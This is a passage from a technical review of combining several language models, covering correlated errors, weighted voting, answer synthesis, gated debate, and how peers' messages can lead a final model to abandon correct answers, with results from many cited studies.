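This matters for gated systems because the gate selects hard questions, where voting can lower accuracy. Imagine a two-option test in which half the questions are easy, with each model right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45% of the time. Every model scores 70% overall. If three models vote on every question, they get 99.3% of the easy ones and 42.5% of the hard ones right, for a total of 70.9%. The whole gain comes from easy questions, which a good gate would have answered directly, while voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions it escalates. A peer's usefulness therefore depends on its accuracy on the escalated questions, and its overall benchmark score is a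 poor guide to that. CURE's figures probably mean that its peers got fewer than 30% of the escalated exam questions right.

On four-option questions, a vote can help even when each model is usually wrong, because the wrong votes may split. Three independent models with 45% accuracy reach 51.6% by voting if their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options and the system breaks ties at random. If two wrong models pick the same option 60% of the time rather than a third of the time, the vote's accuracy falls to 48.0%.

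### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The figure of 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For every pair of models, the paper reports how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Leaving out the questions that either model got right avoids a weakness of simpler measures, which rate two accurate models as similar just because both are usually right.

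| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last three rows come from a regression that estimates each effect while holding the others constant. More accurate models make more similar errors, which is a problem for anyone who wants strong models as peers. On Helm, the regression predicts that two strong models from different developers would share a wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with about 62% for two average models from the same developer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More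 accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

Even models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

These numbers may overstate how alike the models are. Random choice is a weak baseline because exam writers include tempting wrong options, and two unrelated models could choose the same one. Errors in the answer key may also inflate the numbers. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the study counts them as sharing a mistake, and this would happen most often with accurate models. But the cause hardly matters for a system that can only compare answers, because two models that choose the same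 tempting wrong option will still outvote a third that doesn't.

### Why adding models stops helping

With independent models that are each right more than half the time, a large enough vote would remove nearly all errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that this fails when errors are correlated. In their mathematical model of true-or-false questions, each language model has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. The score adds a part that all models share, which can be thought of as the difficulty of the question, to a part specific to each model. Adding models averages out the specific parts but leaves the shared one. On a question hard enough to defeat most models, a bigger vote only makes the wrong majority more secure. With unlimited models and the best possible way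 of combining them, the error rate is still

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the correlation between their scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated ρ for 12 models on MedMCQA. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. For models that are each wrong 30% of the time, the error floor is 27% at a ρ of 0.75 and 22% at a ρ of 0.45. Peers from other families are therefore worth having, but even an unlimited number of them would leave most of the errors in place.

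The measured gains were smaller still. The test turned each of 4,183 MedMCQA questions into two statements, one true and one false. A selection method built a team one model at a time, each time choosing the model whose answers added the most information about which statements were true. Its best team had five models from four developers: GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This team was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, nearly all from OpenAI. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time, so adding the other four models lowered the error rate by roughly half a percentage point. Favouring variety over accuracy gave worse results. A method that penalised similar answers chose Llama 3.1 8B, which was 66% accurate, as its second model, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

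Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, objects that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how well a group can do. The limit is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, because no vote or router can pick a right answer that no model gave, although a final model that writes its own answer could in principle produce one. For example, three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, can give different group results depending on how their errors overlap. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, a perfect selector would score 100%, because at least one model is always right, but a majority vote would score 25%. If instead either all three or exactly one is wrong on each question, the selector and the vote would both score 75%.

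Pairwise correlations seem to underestimate how often all the models in a large group fail together. All 67 models in Chen's pool failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and the gap grows with the size of the pool, so it may matter little for a system with three peers. Turkmen and colleagues found that a similar statistical model matched the joint errors of their 12 models well. The result more relevant to medicine is that all the models failed on the same 12.7% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond when they had to answer without options. With four options and dozens of models, one will often pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

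Even when at least one model in a group answers correctly, a majority vote usually does no better than the group's best model. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every possible trio from 30 models and tested them on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic benchmark MMLU. In every trio, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right, but a majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the 4,060 trios. The figure was 19% when Kim used separate questions to pick the best member, as a designer would have to.

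### Errors in the same direction

Numerical estimates show shared errors in more detail because each error has a size and a direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 estimation questions, similar to asking how many piano tuners work in a city. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10,000 for a true value of 1,000 has an error of +1.

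They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its attempts share, and the single attempt's deviation from that average. The shared part made up 91% of the variance for the median model. Averaging removes only the rest, so averaging 30 attempts by one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the attempts on each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

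Different models also erred on the same questions in the same direction. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but even with that tendency removed, their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. We can translate correlation into an effective number of independent estimates:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so three are worth about 1.4 independent answers, and 30 are worth only 1.65.

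Mixing models did help a little. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, which gave short answers without extended reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently. The task was also rough estimation, which is unlike recalling a fact such as a drug interaction. Still, the study shows that averaging or voting can produce agreement without removing a bias that all the models share.

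### Several models, or one model several times?

If different models share so many errors, asking the best one repeatedly may work just as well. This became disputed after *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a layered system in which several open models answer a prompt and other models merge the answers. The system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. That benchmark measures how often a judge model picks a system's answers over GPT-4's, not whether the answers are correct.

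Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the merging step but replaced the six different models with six samples from the strongest one. The win rate rose from 59.1% for a two-layer mixture to 65.7%. The six models' individual win rates ranged from 25% to 53%, so the mixture had to merge many weaker answers.

The tests of correctness used three small models: one general, one for mathematics and one for code. Each test compared six samples from the specialist with 13 mixtures, using the same model to merge the answers.

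| Test | Best mixture | Best single model, six samples |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.90% | 69.01% |
| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 47.00% | 50.75% |
| MATH | 67.62% | 68.42% |

The difference on MMLU is about three questions in 3,000. Choosing the specialist also requires knowing the type of question in advance. When Li and colleagues used the same model for all three tests, the best single model averaged 59.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best mixture.

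Their results as a whole count less strongly against mixing models than the headline number does. Across about 70 combinations of models and sampling settings, accuracy rose with both the quality and the diversity of the answers, but more steeply with quality. A one-standard-deviation increase in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for the same increase in diversity. In another experiment, they merged 30 samples from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the second model was equally good, and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5 points weaker.

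Later work supports the view that mixing pays when the models are about equally strong. Chen reports that a diverse ensemble beat repeated samples from one model at matched quality. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the outcome also depends on the combining step. If s is the combiner's skill, with 0 for a random choice among the answers and 1 for always picking the best, a mixed team beats its best member only when

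s > (best member − team average)/(best available answer − team average)

Suppose the best member scores 75, the team averages 70, and a perfect selector would score 85. To beat the best member, the combiner needs a skill above 5/15, or one third. When the members are nearly equal in strength, the numerator is close to zero, so even a mediocre combiner is good enough.

Maryanskyy and colleagues found that when judge models chose among answers from a team of different models, the chosen answers had an 81% win rate against a single model across 42 tasks. The win rate was 51% when the judges chose among answers from three copies of one model, and 18% when the mixed team's answers were merged into one text. These figures overstate the benefit of selection, because the judging that chose the answers overlapped with the judging that scored them. With independent judges, the order of the results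 stayed the same, but the paper reports that win rates fell by 53% to 67%.

How strong the peers are relative to the final model can matter more than any of this. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) gave one final model 200 factual questions, with candidate answers from either a weaker or a stronger panel of three models.

| What the final model saw | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
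|---|---|---|
| No candidate answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same candidate answer three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Answers from three different models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The weaker panel lowered accuracy by 5 points and the stronger one raised it by 15.5. More than half of that gain came from seeing a single strong answer, which a cascade also provides. The other two models added 6.7 points over that single answer but only 3.3 over the same answer repeated three times, so the apparent value of diversity depends heavily on the baseline. The stronger panel also had a far larger reasoning budget. The experiment doesn't test Li and colleagues' alternative, because copying an answer isn't the same as sampling a new one.

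### Measuring complementarity before choosing peers

A designer can check most of this with a set of questions that have known answers. The first step is to run the primary model and its gate, keep only the questions that the gate escalates, and have each candidate peer answer those. Here are invented results for two candidates on the 250 escalated questions from before, of which the primary model gets 110 right:

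| | Peer A | Peer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 250 | 115 | 100 |
| Right where the primary model is wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong where the primary model is right | 15 | 60 |
| Net gain if the system always adopts the peer's answer | +5 | −10 |
| Net gain at Ali's average rates | +4 | +7 |
| Net gain if the system always chooses correctly | +20 | +50 |

Peer A is more accurate than Peer B, but most of the questions it gets right are ones the primary model also gets right. Peer B could repair far more errors, provided that the combining step can identify when to use its answers. The fifth row uses rates from Ali's SuperGPQA experiment, which pooled the two models' samples in a vote that gave the weaker model 40% of the weight. On average, this vote made 34% of the possible repairs and spoiled 17% of the answers at risk. A different combining step will have different rates. For 11 of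 Ali's 45 pairs on GPQA Diamond, no vote weighting he tried beat the primary model alone.

The designer should also count the escalated questions on which the primary model and all the peers are wrong, because counts for single peers don't show how a team will perform. If there are 100 such questions among the 250, no vote can raise accuracy on escalated questions above 60%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, include the final model in the test. In the basic form of their method, the final model answers the labelled questions using each candidate's responses in turn. The designer keeps the candidate that helps most, then repeats the process to find the next one. The most helpful peer was sometimes weak on its own, so a ranking by accuracy would have missed it. A few hundred labelled questions were enough, but testing each candidate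 requires a new round of calls to the final model. Zhang and colleagues therefore also propose a version that selects peers by how well their answers jointly predict the right one, without calling the final model.

The designer should include resampling the primary model among the candidates, because Li and colleagues' results suggest it could work as well as asking a different model. The designer should then confirm the choice on new questions, as with the gate's threshold.

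## How are the peers' answers combined?

Well-chosen peers supply right answers, and the combining rule determines how many of those answers reach the user. The simplest rule counts votes, while in the most elaborate one the models criticise each other's answers over several rounds. More elaborate rules use more of what the peers wrote, but they need more tokens, a capable final model or questions with known answers.

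### Counting votes

A plurality vote returns the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half the models gave it. Most papers call this majority voting. It needs no training or further model calls, but a program must be able to tell when two answers match. It also ignores the reasoning behind the answers.

Votes can also tie. With two peers, as in CURE, every disagreement is a tie unless the primary model's first answer counts as a third vote. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) settle close votes using the reasoning in the replies. A language model splits each reply into steps, a program groups equivalent steps, and an answer scores higher when many replies contain the steps that lead to it. On tied votes, this method was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random draw. Over all questions, it was only slightly more accurate than the plain vote (69.4%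 against 69.0%) and used four times as many tokens.

### Weighting the votes

If some peers are more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. The standard weight for a model that is right with probability p is its log-odds:

w = ln(p/(1 − p))

A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Suppose the 90% model picks one of two options and two 60% models pick the other. The 90% model's choice wins, 2.20 to 0.81. It would take six 60% models to outvote it.

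These weights follow from the probability of the observed votes. If the first option is right, the votes had a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the second is right, they had a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first option is therefore four times as likely, if both were equally likely beforehand. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of weighted votes.

A plurality vote among these three models would be right 79.2% of the time, almost 11 points less than the best model alone. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the best model, because it always picks that model's answer.

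If there are four options and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, the weight becomes ln(3p/(1 − p)). The 90% model now gets 3.30 and the two 60% models together get 3.01. The pair nearly wins because two models seldom pick the same wrong option by chance. A model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. If the low figures for CURE's peers on MedQA are accuracies on escalated questions, Phi-4's vote on those questions should get a weight of 0.07 and Gemma's a slightly negative weight. Weights based on whole-benchmark accuracy would have given both models far too much influence.

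Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the models' errors are independent: given the right answer, one model's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Suppose two models that are each 70% accurate disagree with an 80% accurate model on a two-option question. Their combined weight is 1.69, which exceeds the third model's 1.39, so their answer wins. But if the two are near copies that always give the same answer, they should count as one vote, with a weight of 0.85, and the 80% model's answer should win. Real models often choose the same wrong option, so the formula overstates the evidence from their agreement. A designer can reduce the weights of models that tend to fail together, but measuring this takes more labelled questions than measuring accuracy does.

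Even rough weights can help. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that mixed teams of small open models did better when each member's vote counted in proportion to its accuracy. Weights can also vary by question, based on the model's stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an experiment in which votes weighted by calibrated confidence did slightly better than equal votes or votes weighted by raw confidence.

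### Selecting or rewriting an answer

A vote can't recover a right answer that only one peer gave, unless that peer's vote has a large weight. *Selection* can recover it because a scorer or a language model reads the candidates and picks one. In *synthesis*, the final model writes its own answer, so it can combine a correct step from one reply with a correct fact from another. However, persuasive wrong replies can lead the model to drop a right answer.

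Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to synthesise answers. They took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers and drew 128 solutions to each from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They divided these into sets of eight and called a set "hard" if its most common answer was wrong. The training data contained every hard set and half as many easy ones. They then used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-1.7B to read each set and write a final solution, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Copying the most common answer gets no reward on a hard set, so the model has to learn to check the solutions.

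Training on hard sets alone gave results close to those of the untrained model, and so did using all the easy sets, which outnumbered the hard ones. Adding a smaller number of easy sets, between 5% and 50% of the number of hard sets, worked well.

The test used 120 problems from four mathematics competitions. The table gives the average accuracy across the four competitions for three sources of candidate solutions. The scorer is a separate 72-billion-parameter model trained to rate mathematical solutions.

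| How eight solutions become one answer | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, nothing combined | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
| Plurality vote | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
| Scorer picks the best | 37.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Vote weighted by the scorer | 36.6% | 56.0% | 15.8% |
| Synthesis, untrained model | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| Synthesis, trained model (AggLM) | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
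| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

Without training, synthesis was about as good as counting votes on the first two sources. With training, it beat the vote by 4 to 5 points on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions, which is about a third of the gap between the vote and a perfect selector. The gain was largest where the eight solutions disagreed most. Weighting votes by a poor scorer was worse than not weighting them.

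Qwen3-1.7B solves 33% of the problems in the last column when it reasons at length. Discarding the weak solutions and starting again would therefore have been simpler than synthesis and would have beaten every method in that column, even though it looks like the best case for synthesis.

A gain of 4 points on 120 problems is about five problems. Drawing many sets of solutions per problem reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but not in which problems the competitions included. All the candidate solutions also came from one family of models and concerned mathematics, where a reader can often find an error by redoing a step. Checking can't reveal a missing fact about a drug if neither the replies nor the final model contains it. A hospital could train a combiner the same way on exam questions and its own peers' replies, but Zhao and colleagues don't show how well it would work.

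### Debate on uncertain questions only

In a *debate*, each model answers, reads the others' replies and revises its answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds, usually followed by a vote. Debate lets a peer object to a specific step, but every round adds calls and lengthens what each model has to read. Several systems therefore start a debate only when a gate flags the first answer as uncertain. In most of these systems, the debaters are copies of one model with different instructions, so the results show the effect of gating and debate but not of using different models.

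*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) has Gemini 2.0 Flash answer a question, argue against its own answer and rate its confidence in both positions. A program turns the reply into 41 features, such as hedging words, contrast words and readability. A small neural network uses these features and the confidence ratings to decide whether to start a debate. The network was trained on PubMedQA and a set of questions about images, neither of which was used for testing.

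| Method on MedQA | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% | 653 |
| Vote over five samples | 77.3% | 3,482 |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 |
| Debate when stated confidence is below 0.8 (DOWN) | 79.2% | 1,161 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 1,300 |

iMAD matched the accuracy of full debate with 68% fewer tokens. Debating every question repaired 11.9% of all answers and spoiled 6.6%. iMAD started a debate on only 13.5% of questions, where it repaired 7.1% and spoiled 1.7%. By skipping the rest, it avoided 4.9 points of spoiled answers and missed 4.8 points of repairs. The gate thus saved money but had almost no effect on accuracy compared with always debating.

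The simple confidence gate, DOWN, did no better than a single answer on OKVQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge. It scored 88.1%, against 88.3% for a single answer, 89.8% for full debate and 90.3% for iMAD. Wrong answers often came with high confidence, so the gate accepted them without debate. But Fan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.8, whereas DOWN's designers intended it to be tuned for each dataset. A tuned gate might have done better, though tuning would have required labelled questions from each dataset.

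*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes LASE, a system that replaces open debate with a leader and helpers. The leader answers first. If any token in its final answer has a low probability, or if the probabilities at any of those tokens are widely spread, a helper criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, another helper offers hints, and if that isn't enough, an "expert" explains what is missing. The process stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the confidence check. Only the leader may give a final answer, so the helpers can't outvote it.

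| Test and model | One answer | Vote over seven | Debate | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% (700 tokens) | 86.4% (5,200) | 74.8% (11,800) | 87.2% (1,100) |
| MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 73.0% (1,000) | 73.8% (7,300) | 73.8% (16,100) | 74.2% (1,800) |
| Hardest MATH problems, GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% (1,600) | 84.7% (11,700) | 86.4% (29,100) | 86.6% (2,600) |
| Altered GSM8K problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.4% (400) | 91.2% (2,600) | 88.6% (5,600) | 93.4% (400) |

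The saving over voting is large and consistent, but the accuracy gains are small. On MATH-500, LASE beat the vote by four problems with Gemini and two with GPT-4.1-mini. Changing a threshold so that GPT-4.1-mini escalated 43% of problems instead of 21% raised accuracy only from 74.1% to 75.1%. In the last row of the table, LASE gained 5 points without a visible rise in token use, which is odd. If the leader's prompt differed from the single-answer prompt, part of that gain may not come from the helpers.

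The two papers also report different scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone. It scored 71.3% on GSM8K in Fan and colleagues' experiment and 88.4% on altered versions of the same problems in Yoa and colleagues'. Fan and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. A classifier that reads the text could easily detect an unfinished solution, which might explain why iMAD's biggest gain, 13.5 points, came on GSM8K.

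*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to peer consultation because its debaters are different models. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B both answer every question and debate if they disagree. The process ends once they agree. If they instead keep swapping answers or reach a deadlock, additional models cast a weighted vote. Some of these models read the debate and others answer afresh, so an error in the debate can't influence every voter. The system scored 54.0% on GPQA and 85.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.0% and 80.8% for DOWN.

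*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried to predict from three initial votes which questions a debate would improve. The votes indicated where a debate would do no harm, but not where it would help.

### Is debate better than more samples?

A debate between three models over three rounds takes nine calls, so comparing it with one answer doesn't show whether any gain comes from the discussion or from the extra attempts. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by counting the debaters' votes before any discussion. Averaged over seven tests, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% by voting and at most 69.9% after debating, while a single copy scored 62.0%. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting scored 76.9%, debating at most 73.8%, and a single copy 72.1%.

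The whole Qwen gap between voting and the best debate format comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. Even without arithmetic, discussion added almost nothing to a vote the system could have taken beforehand.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how beliefs change. Suppose a debater's belief consists of S units, and a share p of them supports the right answer. It adds one unit for each of n peers' answers, and each peer is right with probability p. The expected share that supports the right answer is then

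(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p

so debate changes individual beliefs but leaves the average where it was. The argument assumes that models count each other's answers without judging the reasons. Debate could do better if right answers came with more convincing arguments, but in the experiments the debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion can also weaken the final vote by making the answers more alike. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. After three rounds of discussion, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when the five answers were independent.

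A fair comparison has to count the tokens that debaters spend on reading. If K debaters talk for T rounds and read only the previous round's replies, the same tokens would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one sample. Three debaters, two rounds and an r of 0.5 give nine samples, although the debate makes only six calls. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, debate scored 56.7% and a vote at equal token cost about 58.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. He also audited nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a system of several communicating models or copies had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of those it lost its lead to a vote over repeated samples. The nine studies aren't a random selection, since six of them set out to test such claims sceptically.

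The same objection applies when the single model thinks for longer instead of voting. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one model and several multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens for questions that required several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8% across four models and two datasets. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a message computed from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself. This is a good argument against splitting work between copies of one model, but a weaker one against consulting peers, whose training may have given them facts that the primary model lacks.

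iMAD's MedQA results seem to contradict the objection, since full debate beat a vote over five samples by 4.6 points with only 16% more tokens. But Fan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 by default. If they did so for the vote too, its five samples were nearly identical and it had little to correct. Neither iMAD nor LASE was compared with the most relevant alternative, which is to draw extra samples from the same model only on the questions that the gate escalates.

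### What experiments with equal budgets support

Researchers who matched budgets don't all conclude that debate is worse, and some of its apparent deficit comes from how they ran it. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small models, comparing three debaters over three rounds with a vote over nine samples. Debate trailed by 1.8 points at first, but some transcripts had grown too long for the models' input limits, leaving no room for an answer. With larger limits, the deficit disappeared. Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange.

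Debate's disadvantage also shrinks as the budget grows. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a vote over one model's samples matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons at equal budgets, but the gap nearly disappeared when the budget was large. In Tran and Kiela's averages, debate was 3 points behind at 1,000 tokens and 0.6 points behind at 10,000.

Using different models helps, but voting alone provides much of the benefit. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of three different models scored 1 point lower after debating than after voting, while teams of four scored the same either way. The strongest evidence for reading the peers' reasoning comes from Parulekar and colleagues, who gave every method 12 replies per question from the same four open models. ReConcile is a form of debate, and Mixture-of-Agents is the layered synthesis system described earlier.

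| Test | Vote | ReConcile | Mixture-of-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical cases (MedBullets) | 67.7% | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 57.2% | 60.3% | 63.1% |
| US tax law (SARA) | 85.9% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Tracking objects in a story | 52.0% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| All seven tests | 69.0% | 69.5% | 70.3% |
| Tokens per question | 15,800 | 33,600 | 31,600 |

Synthesis gained 5.6 points on the clinical cases, or about 11 of 190 questions, and lost nearly as much on the story questions. The methods used the same number of replies but different numbers of tokens, so voting could have used about twice as many replies for the same money. Errors that the models share would limit how much those extra votes could help.

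Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three situations in which communication between models can be worthwhile: the models hold different evidence, an outside check can reject wrong changes, or the models make different errors, as peers from different developers do. He tested the first situation by giving each of five copies of Llama 3.1 8B only part of the evidence. Debate among them scored 18.2% on four-option questions, which is below chance, while a single copy that read all the evidence scored 92.5%.

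## How can the peers' answers mislead the final model?

Synthesis and debate both show a model other models' answers before it gives its final answer. The model can then change a wrong answer to a right one (a *beneficial revision*) or a right answer to a wrong one (a *harmful revision*). Which is more likely depends first on what the peers wrote. With two peers there are four cases, shown here for the lithium question, where the right answer is hydrochlorothiazide.

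| Peers' answers | Example | To be right, the final model must | Expected number in 250 escalated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | hydrochlorothiazide, twice | keep or adopt the shared answer | 51 |
| Split | hydrochlorothiazide and doxazosin | tell which peer is right | 124 |
| Both wrong, different options | doxazosin and metoprolol | reject both and give a third answer | 30 |
| Both wrong, same option | doxazosin, twice | reject an answer on which both peers agree | 45 |

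The last column assumes that each peer is right on 45% of the escalated questions, independently of the other. It also assumes that two wrong peers pick the same option 60% of the time, as in the Helm data that Kim and colleagues analysed. Real peers tend to fail on the same questions, so splits would be rarer and the other cases more common.

Neither peer gives the right answer on 75 of the 250 questions. The final model can still answer these correctly, but only if its instructions allow an answer that neither peer gave, which CURE's second prompt may not. The two peers agree on 96 questions and are right on 51 of them (53%), so agreement alone doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

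### One message, hidden, shown or reversed

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single peer's message affects a model that could have answered without it. The peer wrote its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, the receiver, got that message along with the evidence it needed, such as text passages or a database description. The researchers kept the evidence fixed and either hid the message, showed it as written, or showed a version rewritten to argue for a different conclusion.

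The five benchmarks contained 750 questions. Three of them (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and a version of MuSiQue) require facts from several passages, DROP tests reading comprehension, and BIRD requires writing a database query. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the messages. The five receivers were GPT-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

A question counted as independently solvable if the receiver got it right without the message in at least two of three runs. Across all receivers and benchmarks there were 2,667 such cases, and the receivers got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong once they saw the message. Kimi K2.6 had the worst result, getting 24 of 75 (32%) wrong on BIRD. GPT-4o-mini got only 1 of 67 wrong on 2WikiMultihopQA.

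The 11.1% figure understates the harm a wrong message does, because the 2,667 cases include many in which the peer was right. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini could solve 58 questions alone but got 12 of them wrong with a peer's message. The peer's message was wrong on 17 of the 58, and GPT-4o-mini got 11 of those 17 wrong, or about two thirds.

The receivers mostly copied the peer's mistake instead of making a new one. In an audit of 82 losses, Gong and colleagues found that 77 ended on the peer's own wrong answer. The reversed messages point the same way. Here are the scores on two benchmarks:

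| Benchmark and original message | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, peer right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| HotpotQA, peer wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| MuSiQue, peer right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |
| MuSiQue, peer wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |

Turning a right message into a wrong one lowered the score by about 39 points on both benchmarks, while correcting a wrong message raised it by 30 and 42 points. In a stricter version, an editing model changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, leaving the rest of a sound argument in place. This edit still turned 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 48 correct answers wrong on MuSiQue and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA. For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 3 of 49 and 2 of 83, which could be chance. On BIRD, the edit had almost no effect on any model that received the message. A stated conclusion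 alone can therefore change a model's answer, but not for every model or task.

### Is it really the content of the message?

Something other than the content could explain these losses, and Gong and colleagues checked several possibilities.

A peer's wrong answer can mislead the final model however its source is labelled, which suggests that deference to the source may not be the main cause. One experiment used 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini got right at first and the peer got wrong, and changed only the label on the peer's message. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers when the label named a teammate, 16 when it named an unverified tool and 18 when there was no label, compared with 1 when there was no message. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern with fewer losses, while Kimi K2.6 lost too few answers to compare the labels.

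Letting the receiver answer from the evidence before it saw the message did not protect it from wrong messages, although the message might also have an advantage when it comes first.

Reviewing a question a second time could also make a model change its answer. To test this, both versions of the experiment included a review step, but one replaced the peer's message with a neutral placeholder. On HotpotQA questions where the peer was wrong, GPT-4o-mini answered 34 correctly only without the message and 5 correctly only with it. The two numbers should be about equal if the review step alone caused the errors.

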